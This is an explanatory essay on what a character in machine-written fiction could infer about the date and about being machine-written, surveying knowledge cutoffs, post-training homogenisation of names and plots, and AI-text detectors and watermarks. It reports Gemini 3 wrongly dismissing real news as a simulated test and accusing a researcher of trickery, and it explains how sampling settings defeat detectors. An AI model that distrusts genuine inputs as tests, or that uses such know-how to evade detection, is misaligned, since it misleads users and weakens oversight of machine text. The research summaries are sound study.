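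TypewriterLM's developers traced two leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series. The library catalogue dated each series by its first year, so later volumes passed the filter. Talkie's developers also found leaks. An earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the full version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A mention of the United Nations by one of Talkie's characters therefore doesn't show that a human edited the story.

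### Can models tell known events from later ones?

Qian and colleagues tested this directly. They offered each possible answer twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess by someone who doesn't know. They used each model's accuracy to locate the end of its knowledge, counting only facts that it couldn't get right by simple habits such as repeating last month's figure. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how strongly one "I don't know" indicates that a fact is later than the model's knowledge.

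| Model | "I don't know" for facts before its knowledge ends | For later facts | Accuracy on the earlier facts it disclaimed (chance is about 27%) | Evidence from one "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 100% | 75% | 1.1 bits |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 96% | 53% | 0.8 bits |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 97% | 37% | 0.7 bits |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 78% | 31% | 1.8 bits |

GPT-5 said it didn't know any of the later facts, but it said the same of nearly half the earlier ones and answered three quarters of those correctly. So a character who doesn't recognise a fact has little reason to think the model doesn't know it. For GPT-5, ten unfamiliar facts would give 11 bits of evidence if they were independent, but facts of one type are not. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of the share prices but got 59% of them right, so it would say it didn't know any of a whole page of old share prices. The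 result for news is similar. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of Pęzik and colleagues' questions about the period from February 2023 to December 2024 and 95% of those about later events, so each refusal gives about 1 bit of evidence that the event is later.

GPT-5's claims to know something were more informative, because it made none about facts from after its cutoff. But Llama-3.3-70B kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

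### How models guess the date

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that models give different answers about the current year depending on how one asks. They first gave 13 base models the words "In 1987 there", replacing 1987 with one year after another, and looked for the first year at which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was" as the next word. On average, that year was within 10 months of the end of the training data. Eight models put it too early, four got the right year and one put it too late.

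One prompt asks for a story about the current year and breaks off after "The year is". Two base models with training data up to December 2023 completed it with years that averaged 2011 and 2016. After post-training, both completed it with 2023. A story that a base model sets in the present may therefore give a year long before the model's knowledge cutoff.

Models also tend to date their own cutoffs too early. Of the 23 models in Pęzik and colleagues' results whose developers published a cutoff, 17 named an earlier date when asked, 6 named the same date and none named a later one. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021 as its cutoff, although OpenAI declares July 2024 and the model's answers about the news stayed at their usual level until September 2023. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so training text contains relatively little about the last months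 before a cutoff.

### Date conflicts

A date in a prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training. Van Adrichem and colleagues put 351 different years in the instructions to a small post-trained model that had seen such instructions in training. The model output the given year 94.6% of the time, but it switched from "was" to "will" at that year only 1.7% of the time. Some larger models did so more often, at best for 53% of the years. So one way to check for a date conflict is to read the verbs. If a character in a story dated 2031 says there will be an Olympic Games in 2028, the date and the sentence probably have different sources.

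Speakers can also know about events after the date of their scene. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume a date just before each event, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Told that it was 31 December 2020, it correctly picked Intel's closing share price for the end of January from four options and labelled the answer a prediction. A broker in a story set in 2020 could make similarly accurate predictions because the model's training data includes the outcomes.

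Human writing contains both kinds of conflict. Historical novelists know who won the war, and some let a character guess it. A character may know too little because he has just woken from a coma, or because the author wrote the story before the date of its setting. George Orwell published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 1949, so its characters know nothing about the real events of 1984. If the author is known, the date of writing shows what the author could have known. In a machine-sampled story, the useful question is whether the user or the model supplied the date.

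### A newspaper in the story

Suppose a model's training text ends in late 2021, and the model is continuing a story set in an undated present. If the landlady asks the postman what year it is, he will probably say 2021 or earlier. The user then adds a sentence in which the postman picks up a newspaper dated 14 May 2026 and recognises none of the names on the front page. The table shows how the newspaper would change the odds of each explanation for a reader who weighed them all correctly.

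| Where the story comes from (all numbers invented) | Share before | Chance of such a newspaper | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, writing by 2021 about the present; the date is a misprint or a hoax | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Human, writing by 2021 about the future | 4% | 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| Human, writing after 2021 about the present | 4% | 1 in 100 | 62% |
| Machine, sampling after 2021 a story about the present | 2% | 1 in 100 | 31% |

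In the last three rows, the scene takes place after the model's knowledge ends. Their combined probability rises from 10% to 99%, so the character now has good grounds to conclude that its knowledge stops before this scene.

The probability that a machine is writing this has also risen, from 2% to 31%, but only because the newspaper made it unlikely that the text is old. A model's own text is always later than its cutoff, so the newspaper's date is compatible with a machine writer. It doesn't favour a machine over a person writing at the same time, and the person remains twice as likely. Even a hundred more newspapers from 2026 could not raise the machine's probability above one in three. To raise it further, the postman would need a sign that differs between human and machine text of the same date.

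The newspaper also has to come from outside the model for its date to be evidence of the real year. If the model sampled the masthead itself, it made up the date. And since the model can't check headlines from after its training cutoff, a front page that a user made up would shift its estimate of the year as much as a real one would.

Real models may give too little weight to the last two rows. Everything a base model has read about the years after its cutoff is forecast or fiction, so a later date suggests that a document is one or the other. Post-trained models have made the same mistake with genuine documents. The newsletter post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how Google's Gemini 3, which had the date November 2025 in its instructions, treated nonfiction about recent events as "a purely fictional scenario". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the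 year 2025* reports that the model accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery until it could search the web. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the older version blames a 2025 timestamp on a computer clock that someone had set forward.

The knowledge cutoff alone doesn't explain date confusion, which can also come from the example answers used in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* measured this confusion with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026. Google DeepMind fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another developer's training set. The confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the other developer's answers to the same prompts were used. Both versions started from the same base model, so the difference came from the answers. Gemini's answers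 to just the prompts that mention dates, 5% to 10% of the total, were enough to pass the confusion on.

How a character explains a newspaper dated after the model's knowledge cutoff may depend more on the model's post-training than on the newspaper. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Gemini 3 noticed a real conflict between the date and its own knowledge, but wrongly concluded that search results about real events were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it.

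## Habits of style and plot

Post-training also makes a model reuse certain names, settings and endings from story to story. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examines 20,000 stories that four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI wrote in response to bare prompts such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appears in 51% of them, a keeper in 48% and the name Elias in 26.5%. About 88% contain at least one of eleven such words.

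None of these stories looks odd by itself, because human authors write about lighthouses too. A reader notices the habit when the name Elias appears in a fifth story, but a character sees only one story.

### Why the variety shrinks

Developers usually post-train a model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which people (or another model) have picked the one they prefer. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check.

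*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how much post-training narrows a model's choices, using a branching factor, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens. Across several Llama models, post-training cut this number by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. The opening of a story usually settles who the hero is and where he lives, so having few options there can limit both. A short opening in an assistant's style also narrowed a base model's choices, so a base model with a chatbot-like prompt may show some of these habits too.

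One cause is the preference data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier finding that annotators favour answers that a base model already gives a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. In theory, preference optimisation multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with how much people like it. If their liking rises by a fixed amount each time the probability doubles, optimisation would raise every probability to some power greater than 1 and rescale. A low temperature does the same to single tokens, but this change applies to whole answers and is trained into the model. For example, if a base model names its heroine Anna 40% of the time, Ruth 30%, Clara 20% and Maud 10% (invented numbers), a power of 3 turns these into 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%.

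This explains why the stories use fewer names, but it should favour common ones, and Elias is rare. It appears about 900 times as often in Hamilton and Mimno's stories as in 2,700 English novels from 2007 to 2021. Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 and found any of the eleven words in only 3,053 of its 78,958 post-training stories. The share of stories containing them was 3% in the supervised stage, 8% in the preference data and 11% in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which many of the other stories contain, and towards whatever is left. They leave testing this to future work.

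Supervised fine-tuning can remove much of a model's variety before preference optimisation begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of OLMo 3 on 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version that learned to reason from two teacher models lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation removed another 4 points. A version trained on broader examples lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 points in preference optimisation. Both ended with slightly over a third of the original variety, whereas versions that had only reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

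In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found the same early drop in fiction. They collected very short stories from two model families at each training stage and measured the stories' surprisal per token under an unrelated base model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 9% in one family and 25% in the other, and preference optimisation did not lower it further. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some fine-tuned models vary more than the text they should match, depending on the model and the data.

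### Names and plots

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages around five pictograms. On average, a model gave its most common name to over a fifth of its characters, and telling it to avoid clichéd names did not change that share. The names are mostly not the ones parents choose. In French, Leo is the most common name both in the stories and among births, but it accounts for 16.6% of the characters and 0.7% of births.

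When the researchers banned each model's twenty most common names, the models began to overuse others. One Gemma model often used Hemlock, and a version of it that its developers had trained to avoid clichés often used Fitzwilliam. The share of English names that appear in American birth records fell from 52% to 20%. A user who bans Elara may therefore get a more unusual name that is also a sign of machine-sampled text.

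Hamilton and Mimno's counts allow a rough estimate of how much evidence one name provides. If human stories with an Elias repeat his name about as often as machine stories do, the ratio of 900 applies to whole stories, and an Elias gives 9.8 bits of evidence for a machine. A story without an Elias gives 0.4 bits of evidence against one. The first figure is high because the prompts left everything open. An Elias is much weaker evidence if the user named the characters or set the story in a Polish post office, and it is no evidence if the name appears in the user's own opening.

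Plots repeat as well. *Echoes in AI* (2025) examined 100 GPT-4 continuations of Kafka's very short story *Give It Up* and found that the same plot elements recurred even where the wording differed. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found that the most popular Chinese models kept writing novels in which a hero sets out, conquers the enemy and triumphs.

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested this on stories about as long as a single scene. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with human replies of 200 to 300 words, and gave the prompts to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Human judges read one story and picked which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story came from a model and the other two came from a different model and a human, the judges picked the model's story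 91% of the time.

When the first story was human, the judges still picked a model's story over another human's 73% of the time, though in only 11 comparisons. D K and Hatzel conclude that the largest models write something like the average human story. A single story from one of these models can therefore look more typically human than one a person wrote, and the sameness shows only across many of them. Raising the temperature to 1 made little difference to models trained with preference optimisation, so sampling at a default temperature hides loops but not this sign.

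### What a longer story gives away

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with machine-written versions. A model inferred a writing prompt from each story, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote new stories from the prompts. The stories average about 4,750 words. Another model answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time.

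A classifier that used only the 257 questions about plot and narration reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for human stories and one for machine stories, and both missed stories and false alarms lower each score. Always answering "machine" would score 45% here. With only 30 of the questions, the classifier reached 84.8%. The table gives some of the rates as bits of evidence.

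| Feature of the story | Machine | Human | Evidence for a machine if present | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows emotion through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% | 1.1 bits | −1.7 bits |
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% | 0.6 bits | −1.1 bits |
| Describes smells | 82% | 57% | 0.5 bits | −1.3 bits |
| Has no subplots | 79% | 57% | 0.5 bits | −1.0 bits |
| Names particular texts or authors | 24% | 47% | −1.0 bits | 0.5 bits |
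| Addresses the reader | 7% | 28% | −2.0 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Breaks the fourth wall | 39% | 67% | −0.8 bits | 0.9 bits |

No feature supplies more than 2 bits, so the classifier's accuracy comes from combining many of them. A reader can't add up the column, because the features overlap. For example, a story whose narrator explains the theme probably has a tidy plot too.

The last row bears directly on characters who say they are fictional. A character who remarks that someone is writing her breaks the fourth wall, and human authors do that more often than these models. Taken alone, her remark is weak evidence that a human wrote the story. (A rate of 67% in published fiction suggests that the labelling model also counted milder things, such as a narrator's aside.)

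Editing the prose hardly affects these features. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the clichés and purple passages in 278 of its own stories, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Plots differ somewhat between models. Gossip moves the plot in 64% of GPT-5.4's stories and in 44% to 55% of the other models' stories. The classifier identified the right source out of six about 68% of the time from plot and narration alone.

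A classifier using simple word counts separated human from machine writing even better, scoring 99.7%, but it had trained on tens of thousands of labelled stories, most of them by the same five models. Russell and colleagues warn that such surface habits fade with new model versions. They cite an experiment in which training a model to imitate human style cut detection of its creative writing from 97% to 3%.

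### Grammar and vocabulary

Outside fiction, the habits show up in sentence structure. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, gave Llama and Mistral models, nearly all of them post-trained, the start of a Wikipedia or news article or the title of a question from a forum for simple explanations. The models wrote the rest at temperature 1. Ju and colleagues then compared the results with the human originals on five measures:

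- reading level
- the number of different grammatical relations in a sentence
- how deeply its phrases nest
- how much of its structure comes before the main part
- the number of different phrase types

In 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and source, the Llama text varied less than the human text. In 12 combinations the human text had a long tail of unusually complex cases, and the Llama text had a shorter tail in 9 of them. On average, the Llama versions of Wikipedia and news text were mostly more complex than the originals, while its simple explanations were simpler or about as complex, as if the models were exaggerating each genre. The models also ended Wikipedia articles with conclusions, including one that praised the letter A as important and versatile.

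A missing tail is hard to spot in one document, since most human pages contain no very unusual sentence either. Vocabulary is a worse guide, because the studies disagree. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that humans use more varied words and phrases than models do. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that human texts had more varied grammar but less varied words. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiment, post-training more than tripled a score for variety of wording in stories, while variety of meaning fell by 63%. The base model's low wording score may partly come from repetitive loops, because the researchers sampled every model at temperature 0.6, well below the 1.0 that its developers recommend for the base model.

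Base models write more like people than post-trained models do. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises another study, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, which also found that Llama's base models matched human text better than the post-trained ones. The post-trained models used present participial clauses ("she paused, gathering her thoughts") two to five times as often as people did, and GPT-4o used "palpable" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* mentions earlier work that found differences between base models and human news writing in word forms and sentence structure. These differences are subtler, so a reader can infer little about whether a base model wrote a passage from the absence of chatbot mannerisms.

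Post-training can also remove a supposed sign of machine text. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found four em dashes in about 8,000 words from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in about 9,000 words from the post-trained version. These counts are small, and if the two versions used dashes equally often, all four would land in the base model's text about 5% of the time. Still, they don't support the popular idea that a chatbot always fills its prose with dashes.

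*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a language model had half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives. The overuse of words such as "delve" is best known from scientific writing. Kobak and colleagues (2025) relied on such excess vocabulary to study how much researchers use language models to write biomedical papers.

### Readers and writers who know the habits

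Russell and colleagues cite a 2025 study, also led by Russell, in which people who often use chatbots for writing recognised generated text almost perfectly. Most readers are less accurate. The frequent users have practice with many machine texts, which a person judging one transcript may lack.

Some of these habits now appear in people's writing, at least when they use the models. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) links AI adoption to changes in how much writers differ in linguistic complexity, most strongly in Reddit posts and research preprints. It is less clear whether people pick up the habits in writing they do unaided.

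Machine text published under a human name is a bigger problem for a reader. According to Russell and colleagues, a commercial detector flagged nearly 20% of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. Suppose the detector was right and those novels use the name Elias as often as stories from bare prompts do. The name then gives 9.8 bits of evidence for machine text over a novel that a person wrote, but only 2.3 bits over a self-published novel with a human's name on it, because nearly a fifth of those are machine text too.

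None of the fiction studies covers the newest flagship models of late 2026, and some used models as old as GPT-4. The names that recur also differ between models. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' stories, Gemma 3 27B often used Tiber, Ministral 3 14B used Elias and Qwen 3.6 35B used Elara. A reader who knows which model wrote a transcript can have it write fifty other stories from similar prompts and count the names and words that recur. A reader who doesn't know may be relying on a list of over-used words from a different model.

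### What a character has to work with

The classifiers in *StoryScope* had whole stories and, in training, a human version of each plot to compare. A character has perhaps 300 words of her own scene and no human version. Subplots, time jumps and the tidy ending haven't happened yet, so she can judge only from names, images and the way people talk.

Suppose the landlady's chest tightens and the kitchen smells of salt and old paper. If the rates for whole stories held for a single scene, and the two signs were independent, they would give her 1.6 bits of evidence that a machine wrote it, which would raise even odds to about 3 to 1. But she has no reason to start at even odds, and chests often tighten in ordinary fiction too.

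The model generating a character may know more than the scene shows. Recent training text includes people's complaints about the names Elara and Elias in machine-written stories, so a model could in principle connect a character's name with those complaints, though whether models can judge authorship is a separate question. But a habit doesn't stand out as a contradiction does, such as a dead uncle appearing at breakfast, because prose in its own family's style is predictable to a post-trained model. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable stories from each stage of OLMo-2's training were to the fully trained version and to its base model. Base-model stories were less predictable to the trained version than to the base model, while stories from the later stages were more predictable to the trained version. This was true even of stories from the middle stages, which neither of the two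 models had written.

If the user wrote the first two paragraphs and the model wrote the rest, the context contains a small sample of human writing that a character could compare with what follows. The narrator's style may change where the model takes over, and she could remark that the world has started to sound different. She would then have grounds for saying that a second writer had arrived, though switching between human co-authors produces the same kind of change in style.

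### When every speaker sounds the same

If the postman, the landlady and a visiting policeman all talk in the same balanced sentences and all notice the smell of salt, a character who listens to them has good grounds to suspect that one mind is supplying everyone's lines, because real people rarely talk so alike. Human authors also give different characters the same voice, as in Oscar Wilde's comedies, where even the butler speaks in epigrams.

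| Source of the dialogue (all numbers invented) | Chance that everyone sounds the same |
|---|---|
| A record of real people talking | 1 in 1,000 |
| One human author | 1 in 5 |
| A language model | 1 in 2 |

With these numbers, the shared manner gives 7.6 bits of evidence for a single human author over a record of real speech, but only 1.3 bits for a machine over the human author. The first comparison would give the landlady new information, but a person reading the story already knows that it is fiction and learns almost nothing from that comparison.

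There is some evidence that models sound like one author. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) concludes that GPT-3.5 Turbo fails to vary the implied author of its stories. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the frequencies of 27 common words, such as "the" and "not", in college essays and Wikipedia entries by people and in ones that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics. The human essays differed sharply from the human entries. ChatGPT's essays and entries were hard to tell apart with one prompt and differed with another, though less than the human ones did.

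However, different people wrote the essays and the encyclopedia. Part of the variation in the human writing may therefore be a difference between writers, and one person who wrote both might vary as little as ChatGPT did. So the comparison shows that ChatGPT-3.5 varies less than a group of human writers, but it can't show that it varies less than a single author, which is what the landlady needs to know. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and its successors may be better at writing in different voices.

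A reader with access to the model can add something to the story that calls for a different style, such as a child's letter or a police report, and sample the next page many times. If the child and the policeman still write in the landlady's balanced sentences, the author is less likely to be a competent novelist but could still be a careless one. The shared style favours a machine over a careless novelist only if it matches the known habits of a particular model. The landlady would have to recognise that model's style, but she has only ever heard people talk that way.

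## Statistical signs, and what detectors compute

Many detectors run a model over a text to get the probability of each token, then calculate the token's surprise from it. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with 25% has a surprise of 2 bits.

The model that supplies a character's lines computes the same probabilities as it goes along, so it has some of what a detector needs. (Whether it keeps a usable record of its surprise is a separate question.)

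### Average surprise

The simplest detectors average the surprise over a passage of N tokens:

average surprise = −(1/N) × sum of log₂ p(token, given the tokens before it)

A low average surprisal suggests machine-generated text, because decoders tend to choose tokens to which models assign high probability. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of this average, in bits. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 500 scientific abstracts and of a LLaMA model's rewordings of them. The rewordings averaged 18 and the originals 43. But LLaMA always chose the most probable token, which makes the difference about as large as it can be.

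A detector usually sees a passage without its prompt, which can mislead it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this "the capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. When a Falcon model scored the answer without the prompt, its average surprise was higher than that of the average human or machine text, so a test based on that score would have classified it as human-written.

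A model in the middle of a story has the prompt in its context, so an odd request doesn't distort its surprise in this way. But it lacks a standard of comparison, such as the usual score for human stories of this kind. An average of 3 bits per token might be high for a legal form and low for an account of a dream.

Some detectors also measure burstiness, the variation in surprise from one sentence to the next, on the theory that people write less evenly than machines. Tarım and Onan define it this way but measured the variation in sentence length, which a person can calculate by hand. The human abstracts averaged 0.33, LLaMA's rewordings 0.24, and abstracts that LLaMA wrote from the title alone 0.31. Individual abstracts typically differed from their group's average by more than 0.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the sentence lengths of a reworded abstract give about half a bit of evidence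 that a machine produced it. A model also has the sentence lengths in its context, but a character could infer little from half a bit of evidence.

### Surprise minus entropy

A detector can compare a text's surprise with the model's own entropy, without needing a collection of human stories. Entropy is the average surprise expected if the next token were sampled from the model's probabilities. The detector subtracts the entropy at each position from the surprise of the actual token, then averages the differences. When a sentence is hard to predict, its entropy is high too, so an unusual topic distorts the score less.

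Suppose that at every step a model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Sampling at temperature 0.5 changes the probabilities to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The detector still uses the model's original probabilities, so the surprise remains 1 bit for the likely token and 2 bits for each of the others, and the average surprise is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.33 bits.

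The comparison is the same as for the postman's sentence. The likely token gives 0.42 bits of evidence for temperature 0.5 and each of the others gives 0.58 bits against it, for an average of 0.08 bits per token in favour.

| Temperature (invented example) | Average surprise | Surprise minus entropy | Evidence per token against temperature 1 | In 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 bits | −0.17 bits | 0.08 bits | 24 bits |
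| 1 | 1.50 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.59 bits | +0.09 bits | 0.02 bits | 6 bits |

Twenty-four bits is a likelihood ratio of more than ten million to one, which would overcome almost any prior. A reader who doesn't know the temperature can treat eight settings as equally likely, and if one of them is right, she loses at most 3 bits.

Longer passages are much easier to classify. A test that falsely flags 1% of temperature-1 passages would catch about 30% of temperature-0.5 passages that are 30 tokens long, 86% of those with 100 tokens, and nearly all of those with 300. Real text gives less evidence per token than this example, because at many positions one token is almost certain and temperature has little effect.

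Bao, Zhao and colleagues built a detector on this difference in *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023). When it uses a single model, the detector subtracts the total surprise from the total entropy and divides by the spread expected from random draws. In the example, the total surprise of 300 tokens at temperature 0.5 would be 50 bits below the entropy. With a spread of 8.7 bits, the score would be 5.8.

### Why temperature 1 leaves nothing to find

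At temperature 1, the difference between surprise and entropy averages zero in any model. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that in a long text the average surprise converges on the average entropy. Each token comes from the same probabilities that define the entropy at that position, so its surprise is sometimes above the entropy and sometimes below it, and the deviations cancel out. They tested this with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling and scoring with only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Some of the long texts were ungrammatical or repetitive, but the surprise still stayed close to the entropy. So a character whose story has become gibberish learns nothing from this test, because the gibberish raised the entropy as much as the surprise.

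The difference is also zero on human text if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Training pushes a model towards this, because if its average surprisal on human text were higher or lower than its entropy, it could predict better with flatter or sharper probabilities. On text similar to a base model's training data, human writing and the model's own temperature-1 samples therefore both score about zero, and the test can't distinguish them.

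Base models are less well calibrated over their own output. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave base models 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a Reddit story or a programming solution and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the models' entropy on these continuations with the models' average surprise on the human originals. The surprise stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy was higher and kept climbing. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally samples something that appeared only once in its training data, and that the unfamiliar context then disrupts its later predictions.

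Models with 70 billion parameters did nearly as badly on prose as models with one billion. At the rate Cao and colleagues' theory predicts for stories, cutting the gap to a tenth would take ten billion times as much training data.

Cao and colleagues' result is the best support so far for Janus's claim that generated text drifts away from a model's training text. They averaged 5,000 samples for each model and kind of text, whereas Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled only twenty continuations from a base model, which stayed roughly flat. Surprise minus entropy can't reveal the drift, because both rise together. To notice it, a model would have to compare its uncertainty on page ten with its usual uncertainty on page ten of a human story.

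The test works better for post-trained models, which are often more confident than human text warrants. Suppose post-training changes the probabilities in the example to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while people still choose the three tokens 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. The model's entropy and the average surprise of its own temperature-1 text are then both 0.92 bits, but the average surprise of human text is 1.82 bits. A hundred tokens would be plenty to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised the surprise of human text, by amounts that varied with the model family and size.

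Even then, the test detects a model's own text, not machine text in general. When Mudireddy and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT, the surprise was several standard deviations above the entropy for both. Some of the excess is probably because they calculated the entropy from only 100 tokens, while the texts could include others.

### Detectors that bring in a second model

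The best possible detector would need the true probability of the text as human writing, and a base model's best estimate of that is the probability it assigns to the text. Many detectors therefore use something else to represent human writing, such as rewrites of the passage or a second model. Koike and colleagues classify these detectors by what they use.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, use rewrites. Their detector blanks out random pairs of words until 15% of the passage is missing, and T5, a model trained to fill gaps, supplies replacements. After about a hundred such rewrites, the detector computes

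score = log p(passage) − average of log p(rewrites)

and divides by the spread among the rewrites. The idea is that a model's own text sits near a peak of its probabilities, so most changes make it less likely, while changes to human text can go either way.

The postman's sentence has invented probabilities of 60% for "box", 25% for "slot" and 12% for "bag". If the sentence ends in "box" and the rewrites end in "slot" and "bag", the score is 1.8 bits. If it ends in "slot" and the rewrites end in "box" and "bag", the score is −0.1 bits. A person or a machine could write either ending, so the detector has to average over many words.

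DetectGPT identified fake news by a 20-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training. On stories, averaged over five models, DetectGPT scored 0.97 and average surprise alone scored 0.95, so DetectGPT's rewrites added little there.

A model in the middle of a story can't do this calculation. Each changed word alters the context for everything after it, so every rewrite requires a separate run from that point. The landlady could say a sentence and then rephrase it, but the first version would change the probability of the second.

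Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, uses a second model. It computes

score = (average surprise of the text to model A) / (average surprise to model A if model B chose each token)

The second average estimates how surprising any machine's continuation would be at the same positions. Human text scores around 1, and the detector flags anything below about 0.9. The capybara passage scored 0.73. Hans and colleagues used a base model and its post-trained version, because the method works best when the two models are similar. If A and B are the same model, the score becomes surprise divided by entropy, which has the same blind spot at temperature 1.

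Only one model makes predictions at any step of a story, so a base model has no second model to use as B. A post-trained model began as a base model, but it no longer computes the base model's probabilities.

### Classifiers and watermarks

Trained classifiers learn from labelled texts instead of using a formula. Dubois and colleagues trained several on text from Llama-3.2-3B. A classifier trained on a mixture of all the sampling settings was at least 95% accurate on each setting. One trained only on text sampled at temperatures below 1 was 63% accurate on text sampled at temperatures above 1.

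Unfamiliar human writing caused more errors. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the human news articles in the test with articles from another source, average accuracy fell to 72%. If half of the test texts were human and the classifier caught about 96% of the machine text, it must have flagged about half of the new human articles as machine-written. Mitchell and colleagues similarly found that detectors trained on GPT-2's output did well on English news, did worse on medical answers, and failed on German.

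A character has one unlabelled story and no labelled examples. The model's training text may have included samples described as machine-written, and the model could in principle have learned to recognise them. But those samples came from earlier models, and classifiers tend to fail on text from sources that weren't in their training data.

A watermark is a sign that a developer adds on purpose. In the scheme Tarım and Onan describe, the decoder makes a random subset of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, slightly more likely. According to Ganie's *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025), a secret key controls the bias. Suppose, for illustration, that green tokens make up half of ordinary text and 60% of watermarked text. Anyone with the key can count them, and each token of watermarked text gives an average of about 0.03 bits of evidence for the watermark, or nearly 9 bits in 300 tokens.

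Without the key, nobody knows which tokens to count. Any passage has a high share of green tokens if you choose the green subset after seeing the text. The decoder applies the key outside the model, so the landlady couldn't use it unless someone wrote it into her story, and even then she would have to count the tokens herself.

### Sampling settings and length

Detectors based on surprise depend on the decoder almost as much as on the model. In a 2025 experiment by Dubois and colleagues, the detectors used Llama-3.2-3B, which had written the machine text, together with its post-trained version. This setup should be close to ideal for detection. Human text had an average perplexity of 14.3.

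| Setting | Average perplexity | Fast-DetectGPT (AUROC) | Binoculars (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Top-k with k = 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Small penalty on repeated words (1.05) | 107.6 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612.5 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

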